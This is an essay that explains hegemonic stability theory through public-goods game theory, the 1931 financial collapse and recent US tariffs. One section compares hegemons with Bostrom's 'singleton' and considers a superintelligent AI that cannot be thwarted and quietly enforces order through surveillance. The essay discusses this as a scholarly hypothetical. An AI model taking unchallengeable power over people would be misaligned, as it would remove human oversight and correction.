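# Hegemonic stability theory and what it implies for a minimal AI singleton

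## What is hegemonic stability theory, and why compare a hegemon with a singleton?

Hegemonic stability theory is the view in international relations that an open and orderly international system depends on one dominant state, a hegemon, and weakens when that state declines. Its supporters mainly cite the century before the First World War, when Britain led the world economy, and the decades after 1945, when the United States did. The theory began in 1973 as an explanation of why the Great Depression, which fell between those periods, was so deep.

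The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton has no rivals, unlike a hegemon, which is the strongest of many independent states. The two are worth comparing because some writers on advanced AI have imagined a singleton that would only keep the peace and prevent catastrophes, leaving the rest to others. That is close to the job that economists and political scientists had already described for hegemons. Nobody has observed a singleton, but hegemons have existed, and scholars have argued for fifty years about what they did and why their position eroded.

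### Five terms

To illustrate the theory's basic terms, suppose a dozen households and a dairy farm share a private country lane, with no council to maintain it and no contract about who pays.

**Anarchy**, in international relations, means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. The neighbours on the lane may get on well, but nobody can order anybody else to fill a pothole. Germany's tariff increase of 1879 is an example among states. The political scientist Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, treats it as the main breach in a European movement towards freer trade that had lasted half a century. Other governments could complain or raise their own tariffs, but they had no higher government to appeal to.

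A **public good** is something that nobody can keep others from using, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. The lane's surface is a public good because the lane has no gate and one more car makes no difference. In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, the political scientist Gilpin (1987) gives the international example of a stable currency, which makes trade easier for everyone, whether or not they help to keep it stable. He also lists open trade and, as a more debatable case, international security. Open trade is only partly public because the supplier can withhold it. As Gilpin points out, a large country can admit its friends' goods and shut out those of its enemies. This matters because every version of the theory depends on the assumption that the goods are public, as Snidal (1985) observed in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*.

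**Free riding** means benefiting from a public good without helping to provide it. On the lane, the free rider is the household that drives to work every day and never buys gravel. The United States came close to free riding in the nineteenth century. By Krasner's account, it was protectionist for almost the whole century, while Britain kept its own market open.

A **hegemon** is a state strong enough, and willing, to set and uphold the main rules among states that remain formally independent. The dairy farm is in this position on the lane because it owns the only tractor and needs a good surface for its milk tankers more than anyone else needs one for a car. The United States was in this position after 1945, when it and its allies set up the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Between the wars, the United States was the standard example of a state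 that was strong enough to be a hegemon but not willing.

A **regime** is a set of shared rules, norms and procedures that governs one area of relations between states. The neighbours may all drive at ten miles an hour and give way to whoever is coming uphill, and after a while everyone expects it. Krasner's later definition also includes shared expectations, describing rules "around which actor expectations converge". Gilpin's examples are the gold standard of the nineteenth century and the Bretton Woods system, the monetary arrangement of the postwar decades. Civil aviation also has a regime. *Why Do Global Public Goods* (2024) notes that airliners can cross borders quickly and safely only because national aviation services have harmonized what they do.

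### How the theory arose

Charles Kindleberger (1910–2003), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through his work in government. Early in 1947, while he headed the US State Department's section for German and Austrian economic affairs, he and two other economists drafted a recovery programme for Europe that became the basis of the Marshall Plan, the American aid scheme. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of these debates, even calls the theory "simply the Marshall Plan writ large".

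In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so wide, deep and long because no country took responsibility for steadying the world economy: "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". His central case is the crisis of 1931. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* describes how it began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. It spread partly because German banks held deposits in Vienna and London banks had lent to German ones. Fear also spread it, since investors who had seen one large bank fail could not know which others were sound.

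A lender with enough money might have stopped this early. Kindleberger (1988) reviews the candidates in *The 1930s and the 1980s*. The Bank for International Settlements, a new institution for cooperation between central banks, tried to mobilize loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means but, in his view, did not yet recognize their international responsibilities.

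Kindleberger concluded from this history, in an often-quoted sentence, that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Much of the later dispute is about whether there must be only one. The events of 1931 are good evidence that somebody has to stabilize the world economy, but they cannot show that it must be a single country, because in 1931 no country did it, alone or with others.

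The idea found a ready audience in the United States, where many scholars believed that their own country's dominance was ending. Cohen gives the figures that impressed them. The American share of world output had been about a third in 1950 and was under a quarter twenty-five years later. In 1971 Washington stopped converting dollars into gold, which brought down the Bretton Woods system. (Cohen, who shared the belief at the time, now thinks that it was largely mistaken: much of the fall was other countries recovering from the war.)

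Two political scientists of the realist school, which explains world politics chiefly by the power and interests of states, then took up Kindleberger's argument. Robert Gilpin's *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) repeated the claim that a liberal world economy needs a power to manage it, and added that, historically, a succession of great national economies had become dominant and shaped the system. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he developed this into a general theory of change. In his account, the most powerful members of an international system build it to suit themselves, but a hegemon's order lasts only until power shifts and a serious challenger appears. Rising states then try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose by trying.

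Krasner's 1976 paper is narrower, since it deals only with trade in goods, but it is more explicit about why a hegemon would want an open system. He assumed that states pursue income, growth, social stability and political power, and worked out how open trade affects each for states of different size and development. A small country gains a lot of income from trade but suffers more upheaval at home when world prices change. A very large and advanced economy does well on almost every count. Its income rises, and its growth rises too as long as its technological lead is widening. The upheaval is mild because foreign trade is a small part of its economy. It also has political power over its partners, because it can threaten to close its market knowing that closure would hurt them more. Such a state has its own reasons to prefer open trade, and it has the resources to "entice or compel" others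 to accept it.

Krasner concluded that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is still rising. In his model, a world of many small, highly developed states could also be open without a hegemon, but he doubted this would happen because those states would still have to agree on a form of money that everyone trusted. A few very large states at unequal levels of development would probably end up with closed markets.

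Robert Keohane coined the phrase "hegemonic stability theory" in a 1980 paper, though he did not believe the theory and his own work with Joseph Nye stressed interdependence between countries. He summarized it as the claim that strong regimes with precise and well-obeyed rules are most likely to develop when a single country dominates, and can be expected to weaken when its dominance fades. In *The old IPE and the new*, Keohane (2009) remembers that Kindleberger's book "made a great impact on all of us", and that Gilpin and Krasner were the most cogent challengers of his approach. He wrote in *Problematic Lucidity* that Krasner's paper "defined the agenda for years of scholarship", although only half of its six historical cases supported its main proposition.

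Gilpin limits the theory to *liberal* economic orders, meaning those with open markets and equal treatment of trading partners. International economies of some kind have always existed, with or without a hegemon. He also doesn't think hegemony is enough to create a liberal order. The dominant state must favour open markets (he gives the Soviet bloc as an example of dominance without that commitment), and the other major powers must expect to benefit. By his count these conditions have been met only twice, under Britain and under the United States, so the theory rests on few cases.

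### Leadership or dominance

Kindleberger disliked the word "hegemony" and, as Gilpin records, preferred "leadership" or "responsibility". Reich and Lebow (2017), in *Influence and Hegemony*, point out that the word appears nowhere in his 1973 formulation and that he later railed against it, citing his review of Keohane's work, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986). The distinction matters because a country can be dominant without being a leader in Kindleberger's sense. A leader, as he described one in 1973, sets standards of conduct, gets others to follow them, and takes on an *undue* share of the burdens. In bad times it buys goods that nobody else wants and lends when nobody else will.

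The distinction reappears in the two versions of the theory that Snidal separated in 1985. In the benevolent version, the leading state contributes more than its share to a common good and tolerates free riders. This reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. People undersupply public goods when each can rely on others to provide them, so a large member with a big stake may have to provide them itself. In the coercive version, the dominant state builds an order that suits itself and makes others contribute. It may force markets open for reasons of security, or threaten to cut off trade and investment until its partners contribute. On the lane, a benevolent farmer fills the potholes without charging anyone, while a coercive one demands a surface thick enough for milk tankers, charges every household for it, and leaves the snow uncleared outside the houses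 that refuse to pay.

In an interview that Cohen quotes, Gilpin recalled that Kindleberger had seen the United States as pursuing cosmopolitan goals, and that he and Krasner "shifted the argument" to the national interest. Real hegemons have probably pursued both. Gilpin notes that Britain and the United States each supplied the world with a usable currency and used the profit from issuing it to their own advantage. The same policy can therefore count as evidence for either version of the theory, which makes the two hard to test against each other. But they raise different worries. A hegemon that gives too much may tire of the arrangement, while other states have reason to want to leave if it takes too much.

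### The singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all count. Even a moral code could, if enough people enforced it on one another and it directed their behaviour closely enough. Bostrom writes that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

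No hegemon has had either power in full. Gilpin's hegemon can urge other strong states to keep their markets open but cannot force them to, and his 1981 theory is largely about the challengers that a hegemon fails to prevent. A singleton would end the anarchy that a hegemon works under and makes more orderly.

Bostrom brings the two ideas closer together when he suggests that a superintelligent machine might make itself almost undetectable in daily life. It could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security or carrying out "some other minimal governmental tasks". Later proposals for a "night-watchman" AI, with a mandate limited to peace and the prevention of catastrophe, are similar. Such an agency would do little but could do much more, since by definition it would still hold both of Bostrom's powers.

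Kindleberger, who started the theory, regarded a leading state as the second-best arrangement. In 1973 he saw three good outcomes for the world economy: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or countries ceding economic sovereignty to international institutions. He thought the last "the most attractive" and perhaps the least likely, and he ended his book by calling institutions "with real authority and sovereignty" a pressing need. The institutions he had in mind would have authority only over economic matters, which is far short of a singleton.

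One question is whether a minimal singleton's tasks are the same as a hegemon's. Guaranteeing security sounds like something hegemons have done, but Kindleberger's leader mostly lent money and bought unwanted goods, and Bostrom mentions neither activity.

The other question is whether such an agency would last longer than hegemons have. Bostrom thinks a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Part of that answer is true by definition, because an agency that could not hold off its challengers would not be a singleton. But the definition doesn't settle whether an agency with that much power would keep to a short list of tasks, or whether those tasks would lead it to do more.

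## Why might order depend on one large supplier?

Kindleberger based his claim that the world economy needs one stabilizer on the history of the 1930s. The political scientists who took it up also wanted a reason why it should hold in general. They found one in the theory of collective action that Olson (1965) set out in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Applied to states, the argument runs as follows:

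1. International order consists largely of public goods.
2. States free ride on such goods.
3. States cannot organize themselves to share the cost.
4. So a state will supply such a good only if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost.
5. If that state shrinks until its benefit no longer covers the cost, supply stops.

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) summarizes the theory in much the same way: the hegemon's share of the benefit exceeds the total cost, so it is willing to pay. Olson uses the term **privileged group** for a group with at least one such member, which gains enough from the good to pay for all of it alone.

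In 1985 Snidal attacked the assumption that states cannot share the cost. An example with numbers shows how much depends on it.

### When one state gains enough to pay

Suppose five states, A to E, trade along a sea route that has pirates. A patrol fleet would cost 30 and be worth 100 to the five states together, but half a fleet would be worth nothing. The table shows two ways the benefit might be divided among them.

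| State | Benefit, with one large state | Pays | Net gain | Benefit, with no large state | Pays | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

With one large state, the group is privileged, because A gains 10 even after paying the full cost of 30. Nobody else would buy the fleet alone, since even B's benefit of 20 is less than the cost. A could threaten to do nothing unless B helps, but the threat isn't credible, because A would lose its own gain of 10 by carrying it out. So B gets 20 without paying anything, twice A's net gain.

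If each state must either buy the fleet or do nothing, this is the only equilibrium, the only set of choices that no state would want to change on its own. Hovi (1986) gets the same result in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* for an imaginary alliance between Big Atlantis and two countries half its size. Missiles that deter an attack on one ally deter attacks on all of them. In equilibrium, only Big Atlantis arms.

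In this example, decline matters only if A's benefit falls below the cost of the fleet. A's benefit could fall from 40 to 31 and the fleet would still sail. If trade along the route grew until the fleet was worth 130, A would still pay with a share of only 25 per cent, because its benefit would be 32.5. The fall in the American share of world output that worried scholars in the 1970s therefore could not show by itself that the United States would stop supplying public goods. The scholars also needed to know what the goods cost and what they were worth.

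The number of states matters less than one might expect. Olson thought large groups did worse partly because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit. Hovi, following John Chamberlin, points out that this holds only if one member's use leaves less for the others. A sixth state that starts using the sea route takes nothing away from A's 40.

### When two states have to pay

In the other half of the table no state gains as much as 30, so the theory predicts that there will be no fleet. But A and B could pay 15 each and net 10 each, even if C, D and E paid nothing. Scholars drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work call such a group a **k-group**, the smallest set of members who gain by supplying a good together even if nobody else pays. Here *k* is two. Snidal's objection was that a hegemon is the special case in which *k* is one. Hegemonic stability theory is right if states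 cannot act together, but it assumes that they can't without showing it.

A and B might still not pay. Suppose each must commit 15 without seeing what the other does, and loses the money if the other doesn't pay. The first number in each cell is A's net gain and the second is B's.

| | B pays 15 | B pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays 15** | 10, 10 | −15, 0 |
| **A pays nothing** | 0, −15 | 0, 0 |

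"Both pay" is an equilibrium, because either state would get nothing instead of 10 if it backed out. "Nobody pays" is also an equilibrium, because a state that paid alone would lose 15. Each state would pay if it were sure the other would, so game theorists call this an assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an eighteenth-century example from David Hume in which cooperation succeeds. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that his own failure would mean "the abandoning the whole project". Hume thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

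A can expect to gain by paying only if it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to pay. If the benefit were spread evenly, at 20 for each of the five states, two of them could still split the cost and net 5 each, but each would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other would pay. If we grant Snidal's point that a single supplier isn't necessary, the best argument left for the theory seems to be that a hegemon doesn't need to trust anyone else to pay.

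Much also depends on how the states split the bill. Hovi shows that splitting it equally among whoever volunteers can discourage cooperation. If B has volunteered and will buy the whole fleet if it has to, A gets 25 by staying out and only 10 by joining in. If B has not volunteered, A loses 5 by going ahead alone. Staying out is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and neither state buys the fleet.

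Pledges that bind only if others also act avoid this trap, as long as everyone believes them. Hovi's example is from the summer of 1986, when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait committed not to help keep the oil price up unless other exporters did too. If the others believed this, each could see that the price depended on its own restraint.

The states may also disagree about which two of them should contribute. C, with a benefit of 20, could replace A or B, so there are three pairs in which both members come out ahead. Each state would prefer that the other two contribute. A, for example, nets 25 if it stays out and 10 if it contributes. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plumper, 1997) finds this kind of disagreement in a model of the postwar economy. Once the United States no longer supplies public goods alone, several combinations of leaders are stable, and the countries disagree about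 which one it should be. The paper gives the European Community and Japan as powers in this position.

Snidal's models led to a stronger claim, that a hegemon's decline can leave the group as a whole better off. Suppose the states could also choose a larger fleet that costs 60 and is worth 170, shared in the same proportions. In the first half of the table, A, the hegemon, won't buy it, since A would net 8 from the large fleet and 10 from the small one. B won't pay half the cost either, because it already gets 20 from the small fleet for free. A could offer B a smaller share of the cost, but B would be under little pressure to accept. In the second half of the table, A and B know that there will be no fleet unless they cooperate. If they split the cost of the large fleet, they net 12.5 each, against 10 from the small one, so they have reason to buy the large one. The five states then gain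 110 in total after costs, instead of 70.

In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agree that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation but call Snidal's defence of this claim ill-founded. They offer a different model, in which the hegemon may gain from its decline. In the table, for example, A nets 10 both as a hegemon and as one of two partners, but it would net 13 as a partner if its benefit had fallen only to 28.

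Kindleberger insisted on one stabilizer, and two can be worse than one if each is large enough to act alone. Suppose A and B each gain 35 from the small fleet. Either would buy it alone for a net gain of 5, but would much prefer that the other buy it and get the 35 for nothing. This is a *volunteer's dilemma*. If neither can see what the other is doing and both behave alike, in equilibrium each pays with a probability of one in seven, because a one-in-seven chance of 35 is worth 5, the same as the net gain from paying. There is then no fleet about 73 per cent of the time. Real navies take years to build and everyone can watch, so this figure exaggerates the problem, but the temptation to wait is real. Carvalho and colleagues also find in their model of trade that when either of two leading countries could uphold the rules alone, each has an incentive to leave the job to the other, which tends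 to make the rules harder to sustain.

### Are the goods really public?

The example so far assumes that the fleet protects everyone. If A could withhold protection at no cost, it could charge each of the others almost as much as the fleet is worth to them. In the first half of the table, these fees would raise A's net gain from 10 to nearly 70. In the second half, any of the five states could buy the fleet and recover the money in fees, so the service would need neither a hegemon nor a k-group. Being able to withhold protection therefore weakens the case that order requires a hegemon, though it gives an existing hegemon a way to make others pay.

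Gilpin noted that open trade can be withheld in this way. John Conybeare, one of the theory's main critics in the 1980s, went further and argued that free trade is not a public good at all. According to Hausken and Plumper, he argued that countries are also to some extent rivals for the benefits of open markets. He preferred to treat trade as a prisoner's dilemma between governments.

Exclusion takes effort, however. A navy that wanted to protect only paying customers would have to escort their ships one by one, which is more work than chasing the pirates away. Hausken and Plumper conclude that economic openness is neither a purely public nor a purely private good. Except in monetary affairs, a government can shut others out, but it has to watch for breaches and punish them. If punishing burdens the country that does it, punishment becomes a public good too, because every country that keeps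 the rules benefits when another country punishes a violator, and the free-rider problem moves from the trade rules to their enforcement.

In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) model the cost of exclusion as a number that varies by issue. The cost is low for organizations that can simply refuse members, as China found during its long effort to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). It is high for an alliance such as NATO. The United States could not credibly threaten to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to pay towards the common defence.

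Some goods are public because governments choose to make them so. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that lowers a tariff for one member of the trading system lowers it for all of them. This encourages small countries to free ride in negotiations. Large countries tolerate it because separate deals would take so much work: the WTO's 166 members form 13,695 pairs. The public-good premise is therefore a fair approximation for currencies and deterrence, but for trade it depends on a rule that governments adopted and could drop.

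### Gowa's reply to the critics

By the end of the 1980s, critics had attacked the theory's assumptions about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. Gowa (1989) argued in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that these critics had overstated their case, although she did not think the theory was sound either.

Conybeare argued that a hegemon would not want free trade, because the strongest state has the most to gain from exploiting its trading partners. When a country that buys a large part of the world's wheat buys less, the price falls, so a moderate tariff can get it a better price for what it still imports. Economists call the most profitable such tariff the *optimum tariff*. It is worth more to a large country than to a small one, which cannot move world prices.

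Gowa replied that this argument covers only the short run. A firm that dominates its market may keep its price below the most profitable level to avoid attracting competitors, and a hegemon may likewise hold back from using all its market power. The equivalent of a new competitor would be a trading bloc large enough to have market power of its own. The United States encouraged the European Economic Community, which is the obvious counterexample. Gowa answered that the union was probably coming anyway, and that by supporting it early Washington could obtain concessions, such as equal treatment for American companies that invested there.

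The sacrifice may also have been small. Gowa cites Donald McCloskey's estimate that Britain lost at most 4 per cent of its national income by choosing free trade over the optimum tariff. Douglas Irwin put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and close to nothing later, and found that Britain gained overall if its example led other countries to cut their tariffs. If these estimates are roughly right, Britain needed only a modest concern for the future, not generosity, to keep its market open.

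Carvalho and colleagues suggest another reason why a very large state might limit its own power. Companies in small countries have to invest before they can export, and a hegemon could demand better terms once the money is spent. Small countries that foresee this may refuse to deal with the hegemon unless it offers rules that limit its bargaining power. In their model, a country that is dominant but not hegemonic is less frightening, so it can attract partners without such rules and prefers to bargain from strength. Size therefore matters for a reason that has little to do with who can pay for a public good. The same is true in *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), where hegemons promote trade by bringing other countries' policies into line.

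On small groups, Gowa drew on the economics of oligopoly, where a few firms would all gain from keeping prices up and often fail to. States, like firms, have private information about their own intentions and capacities. This bears directly on Snidal's k-groups. In the example, A needs to be more than 60 per cent sure of B, and B has every reason to sound reliable whether it is or not. Snidal's logic survives, but the step from "these states would gain by cooperating" to "these states will cooperate" is longer than the table of payoffs suggests. (Repeated dealings and regimes may shorten it, and much of the later debate is about how far.)

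Gowa thought the theory's worst flaw was its neglect of politics, which most critics had overlooked. Trade makes both partners richer, and under anarchy each has to worry about what the other will do with the money. Two states could in principle divide the gains without changing the balance of power between them, but Gowa thought this unlikely because they would have to know each other's preferences and agree on how to measure the benefits. A hegemon might therefore open its market to allies and close it to rivals, even if opening it to everyone would make the world richer.

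### How contributions combine

The patrol fleet is a good to which everyone's money adds up. Many public goods work differently, and the difference determines how much a large supplier can do alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the basic distinctions, and Todd Sandler, also an economist, later applied them to international problems. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, separates three rules:

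- Under the **sum** rule, the amount available to everyone is the total of what the members contribute.
- For a **best-shot** good, it equals the largest single contribution.
- For a **weakest-link** good, it equals the smallest.

A mission to deflect an asteroid is close to a best-shot good. One success saves everybody, and a second, weaker rocket adds nothing. Emergency lending to Austria in 1931 was similar. The loans Austria received were too small, and one sufficiently large lender could have been enough. A privileged group works best for goods like these. The richest state pays and the others free ride, which does little harm because their small efforts would not have helped.

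Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good is a low-lying island where each inhabitant maintains the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so any inhabitant who neglects his stretch leaves the whole island exposed. The richest family can't make anyone safer by raising its own wall while another stretch is lower.

Cooperation is easier under this rule than it may seem. Nobody can free ride on a weakest-link good, because a member that contributes too little lowers its own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that free riding should be least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot ones. Their subjects contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction. But an experimenter can set the payoffs so that every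 player gains from the good, whereas a state that cares little about the good or cannot afford its share may reduce protection for the rest.

Suppose that the five states need a weakest-link good, such as a ban on sheltering pirates in port, and that enforcing it costs each of them 6. With the benefits in the first half of the table, each state gains by complying if the others do. If E's benefit were 4 instead of 10, E would refuse and the pirates would all move to its ports. A could not prevent this even by spending its whole treasury on policing its own harbours. The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be only about 14 per cent.

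A therefore has to change what E does, by paying or threatening it. A could easily cover E's shortfall of 2 from the 34 it stands to gain, but paying E would give D and C a reason to say that the ban is worth very little to them too. A threat doesn't encourage others to ask for money, and A spends little on it if E believes it and gives in. So even a hegemon that would happily buy a best-shot good for everyone has a reason to use coercion when the good is a weakest-link one.

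Payment may fail with a state that profits from breaking the rule. If E earned 50 a year from the pirates in its harbour, A could not buy E's compliance even with its entire benefit of 40. A would have to find partners willing to pay too, force E to close the harbour, or do without the ban.

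## What does a hegemon do for the world economy?

Kindleberger listed the jobs that somebody has to do to stop a slump from spreading, and he lengthened the list between the two editions of *The World in Depression*. A review of Perry Mehrling's biography of him, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, sets out the change. The 1973 edition gave the stabilizing country three functions:

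- keep a relatively open market for distress goods
- lend abroad for long terms, and lend more in bad times (or at least keep lending steadily)
- lend in a financial crisis, as a **lender of last resort**, which lends in a panic, when nobody else will, to borrowers who are otherwise sound

The 1986 edition added two more:

- police a relatively stable system of exchange rates
- ensure that countries coordinate their economic policies

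Kindleberger made the additions after watching more than a decade of floating exchange rates, which the large economies had adopted in 1973.

### An open market for distress goods

Distress goods are goods that producers must sell at almost any price because their usual buyers have gone. Many appeared suddenly after the stock market crash of October 1929. Kindleberger explained in 1988 that coffee, cocoa, rubber, silk and other commodities used to be shipped unsold to New York, where brokers bought them with bank credit. After the crash, the banks were busy sorting out their loans to stockbrokers and stopped lending to the commodity brokers. Prices fell by 10 to 25 per cent. The price of sugar from American-owned plantations, whose owners borrowed elsewhere, fell much less, which suggests that the cause was a lack of credit and not just weak demand.

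A price fall of this size can bankrupt a country. Suppose a country earns $120 million a year from coffee and owes $100 million a year on foreign loans. If the price drops by a quarter, it earns $90 million and cannot pay its creditors in full even if it imports nothing. It can try to sell more coffee, but that works only if some large country lets the coffee in. Otherwise it defaults, and the banks that lent to it are in trouble too.

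Instead, the United States closed its market further. Congress passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff in June 1930, and President Hoover signed it over the protests of 1,028 economists. More than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger called the result a disaster for a world in which prices were already spiralling down, though he thought it far-fetched to blame the tariff for the crash.

Keeping the market open costs the country as a whole rather little, as the estimates for Britain suggest, but it is politically difficult because the losses fall on the producers who compete with the imports. When cheap American grain arrived in the late nineteenth century and Parliament did not shut it out, British farmers knew exactly what they were losing, whereas few people eating slightly cheaper bread thought of it as a benefit of trade policy.

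The United States is now raising tariffs again. Krugman (2026), in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, puts the average American tariff before April 2025 at about 2.5 per cent. The rates President Trump announced that month would have raised it to about 20 per cent, roughly the level of 1930. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had relied on did not allow these tariffs, and the administration replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Announces New Double-Digit Tariffs on 60 Countries* that when the temporary tariff expired in July, the administration imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 trading partners, saying they had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour.

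On 25 November 2026 the administration proposed another set of tariffs, of 15 to 35 per cent, on China, the European Union, Taiwan and eleven other economies. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) notes that they could cover about three-fifths of American imports, with exemptions for semiconductors and some other goods, and are unlikely to start before February. The Yale Budget Lab puts the average tariff at 11.2 per cent now and 13.9 per cent if the new duties take effect, according to 정's *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (2026). Krugman estimates the current average at only about 7 per cent, probably because he accounts for more of the exemptions and workarounds that importers use.

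The official reason for the November proposal is that other countries make too many factory goods, to the disadvantage of American firms. Surplus goods without a buyer are close to what Kindleberger meant by distress goods, so the tariffs target the kind of trade that his stabilizer would accept. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) gives the Tax Foundation's estimates of what tariffs cost Americans, about $1,000 per household in 2025 and $820 in 2026. But Kindleberger's stabilizer matters most in a world depression, and there isn't one now. Nobody knows whether Washington would lower its tariffs in a deep slump or raise them, as it did in 1930.

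### Long-term lending in bad times

A country that borrows abroad to build railways or pay its debts needs new loans most when its exports are selling badly. A stabilizer would therefore lend more abroad when business is poor. British investors often did this before 1914, because they looked overseas when there was little to invest in at home.

American lending in the late 1920s moved the wrong way. The stock market boom that began in 1928 raised interest rates in New York and drew in money that would otherwise have gone abroad. Germany, Australia and Argentina, which depended on American loans, came under pressure more than a year before the crash. New foreign bond issues in New York fell to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929. They recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but much of this was borrowing postponed until interest rates fell, and the recovery did not last.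 Investors had already begun to sell the bonds of weaker borrowers and keep only those of the strongest.

Kindleberger was less sure why lending then dried up, and called the process "puzzling" in a passage of his book that Credit Writedowns (2011) reproduces. Falling prices made borrowers' assets too weak to support new loans, and the lack of loans made prices fall further. He wondered whether a more experienced capital market than New York would have kept lending. His doubt points to a difficulty with this function, because the lenders were private investors, and it isn't obvious that they should have bought bonds on which many borrowers later defaulted. If private investors refuse to bear such losses, a stabilizing country has to lend public money or guarantee the loans, and then its taxpayers bear them, as they did with the grants of the Marshall Plan.

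### Stable exchange rates and coordinated policy

Two countries share a single exchange rate, so they cannot both set it independently. With ten currencies, nine governments can fix the value of their money against the tenth, but the tenth government has to accept the resulting rates. In a stable system, the leading country usually takes this passive role. The drawback is that it cannot devalue to help its own exporters without disrupting the other countries' exchange-rate arrangements.

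The early 1930s are an example of what can happen without a hegemon. When Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the pound fell by about 30 per cent against the dollar within three months, and about two dozen countries let their currencies fall with it. Their exports became cheaper, while those of countries still on gold became harder to sell. Each devaluation shifted part of the slump onto other countries, many of which responded with tariffs or import controls.

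Under floating exchange rates, governments no longer had to defend a fixed value for their currencies, but large swings were still a problem. Kindleberger complained in 1988 that the Reagan administration had encouraged speculators by ignoring the dollar's rise until September 1985. That month, the administration signed the Plaza Agreement with other large economies to bring the dollar down.

Coordination of economic policy is meant to prevent free riding. A government that spends more in a slump helps its neighbours, because some of the money goes on imports, but it alone takes on the debt, so the others are tempted to let it do the spending. In the late 1970s the Carter administration tried to get the United States, West Germany and Japan to expand together as three "locomotives" for the world economy. Kindleberger considered the attempt a failure. He was equally gloomy about the months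 before the World Economic Conference of 1933, when Poland, Belgium, Britain and others sent Washington proposals for recovery. The Americans ignored them because most amounted to suggestions that the United States spend its money.

Unlike the original three functions, these two are ones a hegemon cannot perform by itself. It can decide alone to buy coffee or lend dollars, but coordination fails if other countries won't take part. Kindleberger thought most coordination dealt with fairly calm periods, and that the critical job was managing a crisis.

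### Crisis lending and the collapse of 1931

On 11 May 1931 the Credit-Anstalt, Austria's largest bank, disclosed a loss of 140 million schillings, most of its capital. The government had pressed it to take over a failing rival in 1929. The Austrian state, the national bank and the Rothschild family put in new money at once, but depositors withdrew their money anyway. Many then exchanged their schillings for foreign currency, which drained Austria's reserves.

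At the end of May the Bank for International Settlements arranged a credit of 100 million schillings (about $14 million) from a group of central banks. Austria used it up within days and needed more. France would help only if Austria gave up its planned customs union with Germany. Austria refused, and on 16 June the Bank of England lent it 150 million schillings (about $21 million) for a week.

By then depositors were taking money out of Germany. On 20 June Hoover proposed a one-year pause in payments of war debts and reparations, but France took more than two weeks to agree. The central banks of Britain, France and the United States and the Bank for International Settlements lent the German central bank $100 million in late June, but the money was gone by early July. The German central bank's president, Hans Luther, then flew to London and Paris to seek a loan of around $1 billion, but didn't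 get it. One of the largest German banks, the Danat-Bank, failed to open on 13 July. Germany closed its banks and then stopped foreigners from withdrawing their money.

Some of that money belonged to London banks, so investors began to doubt London. The Bank of England borrowed £50 million from the American and French central banks around the start of August. At the end of the month, after the cabinet had split over cuts to unemployment benefit and fallen, the new British government borrowed another £80 million from private bankers in New York and Paris. The two loans came to about $630 million, many times what Austria had received. The money lasted until 21 September, when Britain left the gold standard. Foreign central banks and investors then began to doubt the dollar too and withdrew gold from New York. In October, in the middle of a depression, the Federal Reserve raised its discount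 rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent to keep gold in the country.

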